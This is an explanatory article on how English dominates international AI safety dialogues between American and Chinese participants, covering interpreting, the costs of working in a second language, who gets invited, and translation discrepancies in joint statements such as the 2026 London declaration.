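# English as the working language of international AI safety talks, and the limits of interpreters and AI translation

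## AI safety talks between countries and the languages they use

International AI safety talks are meetings where people from different countries discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and what to do about them. The participants may be diplomats, former officials, computer scientists or a mixture. They discuss risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons, and people losing control of systems that act on their own. The United States and China lead in building the most powerful systems, and talks between Chinese and English speakers are the best documented.

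Every international meeting on AI safety needs a working language, in which people conduct the meeting and draft its papers. This is often English, even when half the participants are native Chinese speakers, and English then serves as a lingua franca, or shared language. Where that fails, participants depend on interpreters, who translate speech live, and AI tools are now available for the same job. Few researchers have observed how participants in AI safety talks handle language differences. Most of the evidence comes from scientific conferences, companies, parliaments and arms control, and some of it applies to AI talks better than the rest.

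### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks bring together people who do not represent their governments, such as professors, company researchers and retired officials. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, adopts an older definition of Track II: "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", aimed at helping to resolve a conflict. Participants may well know ministers and brief them afterwards, but they speak for themselves during the talks. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts.

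The Track II label fits American participants better than Chinese ones. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops frontier models with money from the central and municipal governments. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957, had the same imbalance, with Soviet participants closer to their government than American ones. Close government ties can limit what a Chinese participant may say and affect how others understand it. In talks held in English, a short, formulaic answer may come from political caution or from limited fluency, and listeners often cannot tell which.

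Governments tolerate these private conversations because they benefit from them. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, the former US official R. David Edelman said that experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He added that officials have no time for their own hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. Guest and colleagues recommend holding such meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They note that the rule is unusual in official intergovernmental meetings.

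The type of talks also affects who provides the interpreting. Governments already have staff and facilities for summits. A small non-profit that invites thirty scientists to a country house has to find interpreters itself, pay them, and trust them with a confidential discussion.

### The main series

The best-known scientific series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four people started it in October 2023: the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the group has met five times: in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026. At the three-day London meeting, participants discussed AI-enabled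 attacks and drafted and signed a joint declaration. The Safe AI Forum organises the series. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, wrote the 2023 guide with two others.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have also written glossaries of AI terms. They kept meeting through some bad years in US-China relations, which Edelman put down to mutual interest, since mutual trust was missing. His colleague Ryan Hass described the progress as jagged, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

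Official talks have been fewer. American and Chinese government delegations met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not hold a second round for more than two years. Hass, who had earlier worked on China policy at the White House, called that attempt "shambolic". He blamed poor preparation, saying the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. He did not mention language as a problem.

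Presidents Trump and Xi announced in 2026 that official talks would resume, and American and Chinese officials met in Manhattan on 20 September. AI was one item in a larger trade negotiation. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the officials kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

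The two governments gave this dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements in English. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says it will next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says it will meet "in November 2026". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These differences are not translation errors, but researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so an interpreter who hears an American official say "SI incidents" has to know that the official means AI incidents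 of every kind.

People on the Chinese negotiating side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short at the September meeting and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account's article on what the November round might cover, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, puts a shared way of classifying risks first among the possible subjects. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The article argues that they cannot coordinate on anything that depends on these definitions until they agree on them.

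As of 5 December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the November round had taken place. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still gave the date as November. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate round of the AI dialogue. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

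### Three language arrangements

The cheapest arrangement is to use English for everything, including the presentations, the discussion, the draft statement and conversation at dinner. Guest and colleagues, drawing on the experience of Pugwash and of Track II practitioners, advise organisers to plan shared meals and excursions because informal contact builds trust. A common language helps on these occasions, where interpreters working from a booth are not available. English-only meetings also spare participants the wait for each remark to be repeated in another language, but they put less fluent speakers at a disadvantage.

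Organisers can instead run the meeting in two languages, here English and Chinese, with interpreters between them. The interpreters may work in several ways:

- In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses after a few sentences or a few minutes and the interpreter then renders what was said, usually from notes. This takes roughly twice as long, so an hour's session holds about half an hour of talk.
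- In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter speaks while the speaker is still talking, usually from a soundproof booth, and listeners hear the result through headphones. It saves the time but needs equipment and more interpreters.
- Whispered interpreting is simultaneous interpreting without the booth. The interpreter sits beside one or two listeners and speaks in a low voice, which suits a meeting where nearly everyone else follows English.

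The United Nations has six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In formal meetings, delegates can speak any of the six and hear others' speeches in any of the six. Meetings in *n* languages may need interpreting in *n*(*n* − 1) directions, which is 2 for two languages and 30 for six. Few interpreters can work from Chinese into Spanish or from Arabic into Russian, so the UN uses relay interpreting, in which an interpreter works from another interpreter's output instead of from the speaker. When a Chinese delegate speaks, the Chinese booth typically interprets the speech into English or French, and the other booths work from that version. A Spanish-speaking listener therefore hears a speech that has been interpreted twice, and any error in the first step passes into the second.

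Most of the world's languages are not among the six, so a delegate from Japan or Brazil must use a foreign language or bring an interpreter. Delegates also often settle the wording of a text outside the formal session, in informal consultations that commonly run in English without interpreters. In Geneva, Edelman heard from countries with fewer resources that feel they receive the rules of AI but do not write them. For some of those countries, the informal consultations in English are part of the difficulty.

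It is harder to say which arrangement each series uses. The six-language rule for formal UN meetings is public. Tsinghua University's account of the International Dialogues on AI Safety lists the places, founders and organisers, but not the language. Hass and Edelman do not mention language either in about fifteen minutes of conversation about their own dialogue. The scientists' sessions are most likely in English, but this is an inference from who attends. In official meetings between the United States and China, each delegation customarily speaks its own language and brings its own interpreters. The AI talks in Geneva and Manhattan probably followed this custom, though the news reports on the Manhattan meeting do not describe the interpreting.

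### Why English became the default

English is the working language of these talks mainly because researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind today's AI systems, publish in English. Leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML review papers and hold their sessions in English. A researcher in Beijing who wants colleagues abroad to read a result writes it up in English, and reads their work in English too. Much of the field's vocabulary also began in English, so a Chinese engineer may know the English word for a technique before any settled Chinese one.

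The participants' backgrounds also favour English. Yao took his doctorates in the United States and taught at American universities for decades before he moved to Tsinghua. Zhang also has an American doctorate and spent years at Microsoft. The series began with Yao, Zhang, a Canadian and a British professor in California, so English was the obvious common language. Few of the non-Chinese participants could follow a technical session in Chinese. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people from third countries so that a meeting feels less like a contest between two powers, and each new nationality strengthens the case for English.

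Guest and colleagues write that AI experts, "including in China, often have good knowledge of English". They base this on an earlier account of organising a cross-cultural AI workshop, the use of English at large AI conferences, and the general spread of English as a lingua franca. None of this evidence measures how well the experts speak English. It is also biased, because the experts whom organisers meet at English-language events are those who speak enough English to take part. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that some talented people lack advanced English and may be excluded. They also warn that the subject is extremely technical and that some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese, so even fluent speakers can misunderstand each other.

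The use of English is also a political matter. The same guide recommends meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, so that neither side has symbolic control. By that standard, English is a poor choice for talks between Americans and Chinese because it is the home language of one side. It is still used because the practical case for it is so strong, and perhaps because the people who would object most seldom attend the talks.

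An organiser who wants to do better has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what participants lose by listening, thinking and arguing in a second language, even if they read English papers every day. The second is how much of that loss interpreters can recover when the talk turns to the inner workings of AI models. AI tools may be cheap and quick enough for meetings that could never afford interpreters, so the third is what happens to a confidential or mistranslated remark once such a tool has handled it.

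## What speaking and listening in English costs non-native speakers

Someone who reads English papers every day can still struggle in an English discussion, because they have to keep up with whoever is talking and can't stop to look up a word or go back a page as they can when reading.

### From hearing a remark to answering it

Listeners first have to turn sounds into words. In their own language, they do this partly by guessing. When a cough or a bad microphone hides a word, the rest of the sentence usually reveals it. Oliver, Gullberg and colleagues describe experiments in which native listeners used the surrounding meaning and grammar to recover words in noise, while second-language listeners got less help from the same clues. Acoustics therefore matter more to participants listening in a second language. In *Student's Second-Language Grade May Depend on Classroom Listening Position*,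 Hurtig, Sörqvist and colleagues (2016) tested Swedish students on part of a national English exam at different distances from the sound source and with different amounts of echo. They concluded that where students sit may affect their grades.

Accents make listening harder, but they are seldom the whole problem. *Intelligibility in English as a lingua franca* (Reithofer, 2020) cites research in which interpreters had less trouble with accent alone than with an accent combined with unusual phrasing that hid the point of the argument. Native speakers cause a different difficulty because they use the most idioms. When an American complains that a proposal "moves the goalposts", only half the room may understand. Native speakers can even confuse each other, because to "table" a proposal means to put it forward in Britain and to set it aside in the United States.

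Listeners also have to remember the beginning of an argument while listening to the rest. *Does verbatim sentence recall underestimate the language competence of near-native speakers?* found that highly proficient non-native speakers of German did significantly worse than native speakers at repeating sentences word for word. The proposed explanation is that understanding a foreign language stays less automatic even at a near-native level, which leaves less attention for remembering the exact words. The gist is enough in most discussions, but not when people are settling the text of a statement.

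Conversation leaves very little time to answer. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second. Yet a speaker needs more than half a second to plan even a single word, as Levinson and Torreira point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015), so people plan their answers while the other person is still talking. That takes attention, and second-language listeners have less to spare. They may also need longer to find the words, and the words they find may be less exact. Researchers who study English as a lingua franca (ELF) tend to stress how well its speakers cooperate to make themselves understood. Albl-Mikasa, who studies interpreting, is less optimistic in *Express-ability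 in ELF communication*.

Even when a chair slows the discussion by calling on people in order, participants still have to raise a hand before the topic changes. In *Talk and Let Talk*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2018) put Americans and Chinese in 51 teams that worked in English. The Chinese members, who tended to be less proficient, started fewer speaking turns. *Conversational Turn-taking as a Stochastic Process on Networks* (2023) found a similar gap between American and non-American students. In its statistical model, people who have just spoken are more likely to speak again, so those who start more turns also get more of the turns that follow, which may widen the gap. The study did not measure English proficiency, and it offers lower perceived status as another possible reason the non-American students spoke less. Political caution, which can also keep Chinese participants quiet in AI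 talks, is a less likely explanation among students doing a team exercise.

Suppose a Chinese researcher takes a few seconds longer than an American colleague to understand a proposal, and a few more to phrase an objection. By then a third person is talking about something else. The researcher can reopen a topic that everyone else thinks is closed, or leave the objection unsaid. If the researcher does object, the objection is likely to be shorter than it would have been in Chinese. Qualifications are the easiest part to drop, but they may be most of what the researcher had to contribute to a discussion about how likely a dangerous failure is.

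### The extra work for scientists

The best numbers on the disadvantages non-native English speakers face in science come from Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. They surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities who had each published at least one paper in English as first author. To separate the effects of English proficiency from those of national income, they chose countries that differ in both. Japan, for example, is rich and has low average proficiency in English, while Nigeria is poorer and has English as an official language.

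In a survey by Amano and colleagues, among researchers who had published one paper in English, those from countries with low English proficiency took a median of 91% longer than native speakers to read a paper in English, and those from countries with moderate proficiency took 47% longer. When asked how long the same paper would take in their own language, the non-native speakers gave shorter times than the native English speakers, so slower reading in general does not explain the gap. Amano and colleagues estimate that the extra reading time can add up to 19 working days a year for a doctoral student.

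Their figures on talks are closer to what happens at a dialogue. Non-native speakers from countries with moderate English proficiency spent 94% more time than native speakers preparing a presentation in English, and those from low-proficiency countries spent 38% more. The second group may have spent less extra time because some of them rehearse less or settle for a simpler talk, in which case hours are a poor measure of difficulty. More than 65% of early-career researchers from low-proficiency countries said they often or always found it hard to explain their work confidently in English.

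About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish respondents often or always skipped conferences held in English because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

Later in their careers, non-native speakers no longer need extra time to write in English, but they still need extra time to prepare talks.

The sample included no Chinese scientists and no computer scientists, and the respondents estimated their own hours. Machine-learning researchers probably get more practice in English, since their main conferences use it. But the survey also left out people who had never published in English, who presumably have more difficulty. The percentages should not be applied directly to AI safety talks, but the finding that even senior non-native speakers take longer to prepare a presentation probably applies there too.

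### Status and anxiety

Participants also notice how their English makes them look. Most research on this comes from companies that require their staff to work in English. For *Language Matters* (2013), Tsedal Neeley of Harvard Business School studied a French high-tech company with such a rule. The French employees felt they had lost status, however good their English was. Those who rated their own English as average were more anxious than people with weak or strong English. Employees' beliefs about their fluency usually explained their feelings and behaviour better than their actual fluency did. Many resented and distrusted their native-speaking colleagues. Some responded by asserting themselves, others by working on their English, and others by holding back.

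Neeley also worked on *Walking Through Jelly*, for which researchers interviewed and observed 145 members of nine project teams in one organisation. According to CBS News, the teams were in the United States, India and Germany, and the Indian staff took to English much more readily than the Germans. Non-native speakers tried to escape the stress of speaking English, the native speakers then felt excluded and devalued, and each side's reaction made the other's worse. The same thing could happen at a dialogue if three Chinese participants talked among themselves in Chinese during a break, perhaps only to check what someone meant, and the Americans wondered what they were discussing.

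*Language as a lightning rod* (Hinds, Neeley and Cramton, 2014) followed 96 members of six software development teams and described how gaps in fluency help divide people into "us" and "them". It connects this division with contests over power, which are present from the start in talks between American and Chinese experts. The closest match to those talks in nationality is *The Role of Emotions in Intercultural Business Communication*, a study of a Chinese-owned company that worked in English. It found that both native and non-native speakers felt anxiety, which affected how they communicated.

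Fluency also brings influence. *Language fluency*, an article from the French business school IESEG, reports on 249 multinational teams in an organisation whose official language was English. Team members gave more respect to colleagues who spoke it fluently, even after the researchers allowed for gender and personality. According to IESE, the Spanish business school where one of the researchers works, the comparison was among non-native speakers, and the fluent ones also gained informal influence. So a Chinese participant who speaks fluent English can gain more respect and influence than one who doesn't.

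Unlike guests at a scientific dialogue, company employees cannot easily leave, and their promotions may depend on how they sound in English. A winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has enough status to get a hearing in halting English, but a mid-career researcher from a Chinese standards institute does not. Neeley has documented these difficulties more than almost anyone, yet she still argues for a single language to unify a global workforce in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do global firms need a common language* (2018), a radio interview about her book on the Japanese retailer Rakuten. However, a three-day meeting is too short to make up for the disruption of switching to English, which a company that uses it every day has years to do.

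### Reithofer's comparison of English with interpreting

Conference organisers often say that experts understand each other's English as well as they would an interpreter speaking their own language. Karin Reithofer, a conference interpreter who teaches at the University of Vienna, tested this claim and reported the first results in *English as a lingua franca vs. interpreting* (2010).

Reithofer's speaker was an Italian professor of business who regularly lectured and published in English. He talked without notes for just over fifteen minutes about a new idea in marketing. Forty-six interpreters and language researchers rated his accent at 5.5 on a scale where 7 is very strong, but they found him very intelligible. The listeners were 58 business students in Austria whose native language was German. Reithofer matched them on grades and English skills and divided them at random. One group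 heard the professor in English, and the other heard a professional interpreter's German version of the same speech. Both groups watched him on a video wall and wore headphones. The interpretation was a recording, but she had an interpreter sit in a booth and pretend to work so it would seem live.

Afterwards everyone answered eleven questions about the content, worth 19 points in total. The group that heard the English scored 8.07 on average (42%), and the group that heard the German interpretation scored 11.98 (63%). A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reithofer ran the comparison three times, with 139 listeners in all, and those who heard the interpretation scored higher each time.

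Her later article gives more detail on the 67 people who heard the English version. Knowledge of the subject did not help them. Two groups of business students averaged 8.1 and 5.7 points, while student interpreters, who knew less about marketing, averaged 8.3. English proficiency made only a modest difference. In the largest group, students on a selective bilingual degree course scored 8.5 against 7.9 for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. Regular contact with other non-native speakers of English helped more. Students in the same group who often spoke English with such people scored 9.4, compared with 6.8 for those who seldom did.

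The result on subject knowledge is a problem for organisers who rely on experts to work out what they miss. Reithofer suggests that working in a field is not enough and that only very specific knowledge of the topic helps with new material. An AI researcher can probably guess the missing words in a familiar argument about testing models, but may be lost when a speaker presents an unfamiliar scheme for verifying what happens inside a data centre. Reithofer also warns that such failures stay hidden because delegates don't announce them.

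These experiments have several limitations. They used one speaker, one language pair and one excellent interpreter, who knew the topic in advance and had Italian among her working languages. The listeners were students. Each group answered questions phrased in the language it had heard, so part of the gap may come from taking the test in English. Reithofer also didn't compare the interpretation with a native speaker's English, which might have been easier or harder to follow.

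The benefit of interpreting could be larger or smaller for English and Chinese than for the Italian-accented English and German in Reithofer's study. English is much further from Chinese than from German, so interpreting should be more valuable to Chinese listeners. But interpreting between English and Chinese is also harder, and listeners will not benefit as much as Reithofer's did if the interpreter loses the technical content.

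The experiments apply mainly to the presentations at an English-only meeting of experts. Reithofer distinguishes monologue from dialogue. In a discussion, people can ask a speaker to repeat a point, rephrase it to check that they understood, or let a strange expression pass and wait for its meaning to become clear, and she thinks English usually works well enough in these conditions. During a twenty-minute talk, a listener can do almost none of this. An organiser who can afford interpreters for only part of a meeting might therefore use them for the talks and leave the small-group discussions in English. However, less fluent participants also lose their turn to speak in discussions, a problem Reithofer's experiments did not cover because they measured only how much people understood.

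### Judging risk in a second language

Some psychologists have found that people make different choices in a foreign language even when they fully understand the question. In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) asked people to choose between a medicine that would certainly save a third of the patients and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. In their native language, people tended to take the sure option when the question described lives saved, and they gambled more when it described the same outcomes as lives lost. In a foreign language, the wording made little difference. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. About a fifth said yes in their native language and about a third in a foreign one. A common explanation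 is that a foreign language carries less emotional weight, though psychologists still disagree about the cause.

The effect has held up fairly well. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) pooled the experiments and found it both in moral dilemmas and in choices about risk. But *It's (not) all Greek to me* (Dylman and Champoux-Larsson, 2020) found it when Swedes used French and not when they used English, which they encounter every day. Scientists who have worked in English for decades may not show it either. The experiments also mostly asked people to answer hypothetical questions alone, without being accountable to a government. If American and Chinese experts disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable, many explanations are better than the foreign language effect.

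### How much fluent scientists need to worry

These findings apply only partly to many senior AI scientists, because the people in group experiments are usually much less fluent in English. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the Chinese founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, both spent years working in the United States. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025) placed one Chinese speaker in each team with two native English speakers. The 31 Chinese participants were more like new graduate students than like Yao. They averaged about 6.2 out of 9 on the speaking section of IELTS, a standard English test, and all of them had lived in an English-speaking country for less than a year.

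Language mistakes also do less harm in technical discussion. The participants share equations, diagrams and English terms, and someone who has misunderstood a method will usually say something that reveals the mistake, so a colleague can correct it. Guest and colleagues wrote their advice for meetings of mainly technical people, and they want organisers to encourage a joint search for the truth instead of a negotiation. In that kind of meeting, a scientist who is a fluent non-native speaker probably loses little by using English.

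Even these meetings turn into negotiations when the participants write a joint statement, as they did in London in 2026. Small words then matter, and a mistake may go unnoticed until after everyone has signed. The best-known case in diplomacy is United Nations Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Diplomats have argued ever since about whether the missing "the" means that Israel could keep some of them. Chinese has no articles, so a Chinese scientist may discuss the mathematics of machine learning in faultless English and still not hear a difference between sharing "results of safety tests" and sharing "the results of safety tests", which can mean all of them. Word-for-word memory also matters in these negotiations, because people propose changes aloud and others have to compare them with what they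 heard a minute earlier.

Fluency varies even more once officials and security experts join. Some of them speak better English than any scientist present. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who has led Tsinghua's side of the dialogue with Brookings, once worked as an interpreter for Deng Xiaoping. But a retired general, a regulator or an expert on nuclear command may have worked entirely in Chinese, with few foreign colleagues and little reason to practise English. In an English-only session, these participants are likely to say less than the scientists in their own delegation. A computer scientist with an American doctorate may end up answering a question about how a military would respond to a malfunctioning AI system, because the general who knows the answer is still working out how to say it in English. No study has measured the English of the people who attend AI safety talks,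 so nobody knows how many participants have this difficulty.

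## Who is invited, what is read and who drafts the statement

English has much of its effect before or after the discussion, when organisers choose guests, participants read each other's work, and someone writes the joint statement.

### Choosing people who speak English

An organiser who cannot pay for interpreters can invite people who don't need them. Guest and colleagues suggest selecting partly for very fluent English, despite the risk of excluding good people. They also want participants who are well connected to the groups the dialogue should influence and who will look beyond official positions. Neither quality depends on English, and someone who has spent thirty years in a ministry's research institute may know far more of the officials who write China's AI rules than a scientist who speaks fluent English.

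Using English probably favours people who have studied or worked abroad, because arguing fluently takes practice with other speakers. They also have foreign friends and co-authors, so organisers would think of them first even if language didn't matter. This makes it hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from English.

The signatures on the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety give some evidence of who attends. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley helped hold the first meeting, near Oxford. Its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, only four of whom worked in mainland China. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had earned their doctorates abroad, as had Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who earned his in Denmark. The fourth, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of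 Sciences, earned his in Beijing.

When the series moved to Beijing in March 2024, 13 of the 25 signatories worked in mainland China, according to the list in FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The newcomers included the heads of two Chinese AI companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Tian Tian of RealAI, who both trained at Tsinghua. Neither signed at the next meeting, in Venice, where 12 of 33 signatories worked in mainland China. Language may not be the reason, since chief executives are busy and a trip to Italy takes days and requires a visa. Still, the numbers fit the advice in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) that AI conferences should alternate between continents. Local organisers can reach researchers who would not consider travelling far, and they have more reason to run an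 event in several languages.

Organisers can also share the choice of guests. In Beijing in October 2025, an American and a Chinese organisation jointly convened the eighth round of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists among the Chinese delegates the executive secretary of the national semiconductor industry association and a Zhejiang University professor who heads a research department on network and data law. A Chinese convenor can find such people without hearing them speak English, though the published agreement does not describe how the two sides chose their delegates or which languages they used.

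An invitation can also raise an expert's standing at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere, to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. It says the issue gained legitimacy as a possible policy priority in China partly because prominent Chinese figures took part in international events such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Organisers who select for English may therefore unintentionally influence which Chinese experts their government listens to.

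### What each side has read

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in a 2017 interview that Chinese researchers usually know English and so have access to everything published in it, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to Chinese work. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who quote the interview, add that many leading Asian scholars are not fluent in English, but that a far smaller share of Western researchers are fluent in Mandarin or Japanese.

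Chinese participants gain from this when they prepare for a dialogue. They can read an American laboratory's safety report on the day it comes out, as well as the criticism of it, while their American counterparts depend on what somebody has chosen to translate. But Chinese researchers also lose, because their own work goes unread. In 2017 the research institute of Tencent, another Chinese technology company, helped produce a book on AI strategy with long passages on ethics and governance, and it received little coverage in English. If a Chinese participant's counterparts have read nothing of this kind, the participant must spend scarce speaking time on the basics, and the counterparts may assume that nobody in China works on the subject.

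The American side can also get important facts wrong. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite research suggesting that widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research were wrong by a factor of about ten. They also trace how a translation of China's 2017 national AI plan may have misled people. They read the plan as saying that China will become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, then told an audience that by 2030 China would "dominate the industries of AI". The Chinese phrase, 世界主要人工智能创新中心, has no article, so a translator has to choose "a" or "the", and 主要 can mean "major" as easily as "primary". The plan is ambitious even on the softer reading, because the same sentence also has China reaching a world-leading level in AI overall.

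Reading English doesn't guarantee understanding either. Chinese scholars at a 2019 workshop told ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues that people in China tend to assume all Western societies are like the United States, and so overlook how much Europe differs from it on privacy.

The gap is probably smaller now than in 2020. Gabbott notes in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also came out in Chinese. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, publishes an English newsletter on AI safety in China. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, had warned that people might lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. After President Xi's speech to the 2026 conference, contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* examined what he might mean by "inherent and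 secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). But a few specialists do this work, and readers who don't know Chinese depend on what they select.

Reading documents in their original language can help an organiser choose an agenda. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had researchers fluent in both languages read 44 American and Chinese documents line by line, including government policies and company papers. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. People who read only English could not have established this for themselves.

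China also issues its own statements, and English speakers then have to wait for a translation or trust a summary. When the 2026 World AI Conference ended in July with a chair's statement, the news service MLex (2026) published a paragraph in English followed by the statement in Chinese. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) provides a full English version.

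### How the scientists write a joint statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produce their statements quickly. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that in Beijing in 2024 the scientists agreed on a text at the end of the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials on the second. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that in Venice they spent the first half of the event on the text and then showed it to policy experts. They finished the much longer London statement of April 2026 within the three-day meeting.

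None of these accounts identifies who wrote the first draft. Someone on the organisers' side most likely circulates it, and whoever writes it has an advantage in any language because the others need a reason to change it. English adds to that advantage because less fluent signatories find it harder to suggest other wording on the spot.

The London statement was first written in English. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news page about the meeting, prints both versions and labels them "official Chinese translation" and "English original". Tsinghua posted them five weeks after the meeting. It is not public whether the Chinese signatories had a Chinese version when they signed.

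The order matters because translators find ambiguities that authors miss. The English text warns of attacks by groups "with minimal capacity", which could mean little money or little skill. The official translation has 资源极为有限, "extremely limited resources", while Tsinghua's Chinese summary on the same page has 技术能力有限, "limited technical ability". These are different threats, since a rich criminal gang may have no programmers. If the drafters had written the English and Chinese versions side by side, somebody would have had to ask which meaning they intended.

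### Where the English and Chinese versions differ

The two London versions match on nearly everything, including all the main recommendations, but they differ in several places on how likely or how large the danger is.

| English original | Official Chinese translation | What the Chinese means |
|---|---|---|
| "Some damage is now likely" | 一定程度的损害如今已难以避免 | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| "significant damage is likely in the coming year" | 未来一年内可能造成重大损害 | May cause significant damage within the next year |
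| "some frontier AI systems" can carry out attacks that took specialists weeks | 前沿人工智能系统 | Frontier AI systems, without "some" |
| "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | 数千亿美元, 数千万条生命 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of millions of lives |

The translation makes the English word "likely" stronger in one sentence and weaker in another. The errors in the numbers are almost certainly a slip. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so a translator has to regroup the zeros. The translation gives a tenth of the original sum of money and ten times the original number of lives.

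The footnote defining "non-state actors" differs in scope between the English and Chinese versions. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version covers actors without government authorisation, whatever their motives. A private firm that hacks foreign targets under a government contract would therefore fall within the English definition but outside the Chinese one. Diplomats have argued for years about how far governments are responsible for such firms, so this would be a serious discrepancy in an official agreement.

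The English and Chinese versions of the 2023 Oxford statement differ in fewer places, but the differences are more important. In the English text on CHAI's page, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades, while the Chinese text uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". The English text says that developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross certain red lines. The Chinese text says they must (必须) prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like a licensing system. A Chinese official who read only the Chinese version would think that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed a flat prediction and a demand for licences.

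The differences show no sign of a political slant, because the Chinese is sometimes stronger than the English and sometimes weaker. They more likely come from haste and from translators who preferred a smooth sentence to an exact one. They could still affect policy. Zhang Ya-Qin said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy. As a founder he has reason to think well of the statements, but if he is right, Chinese officials were probably working from the Chinese text.

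FAR.AI's and CHAI's pages on the series give different Chinese translations of the Oxford statement's opening sentence. Where the English has "unacceptable risks", one Chinese version has "unacceptable" (不可接受) and the other has "intolerable" (不可容忍). Neither page indicates which version the signatories approved.

### The treaty rule on several languages

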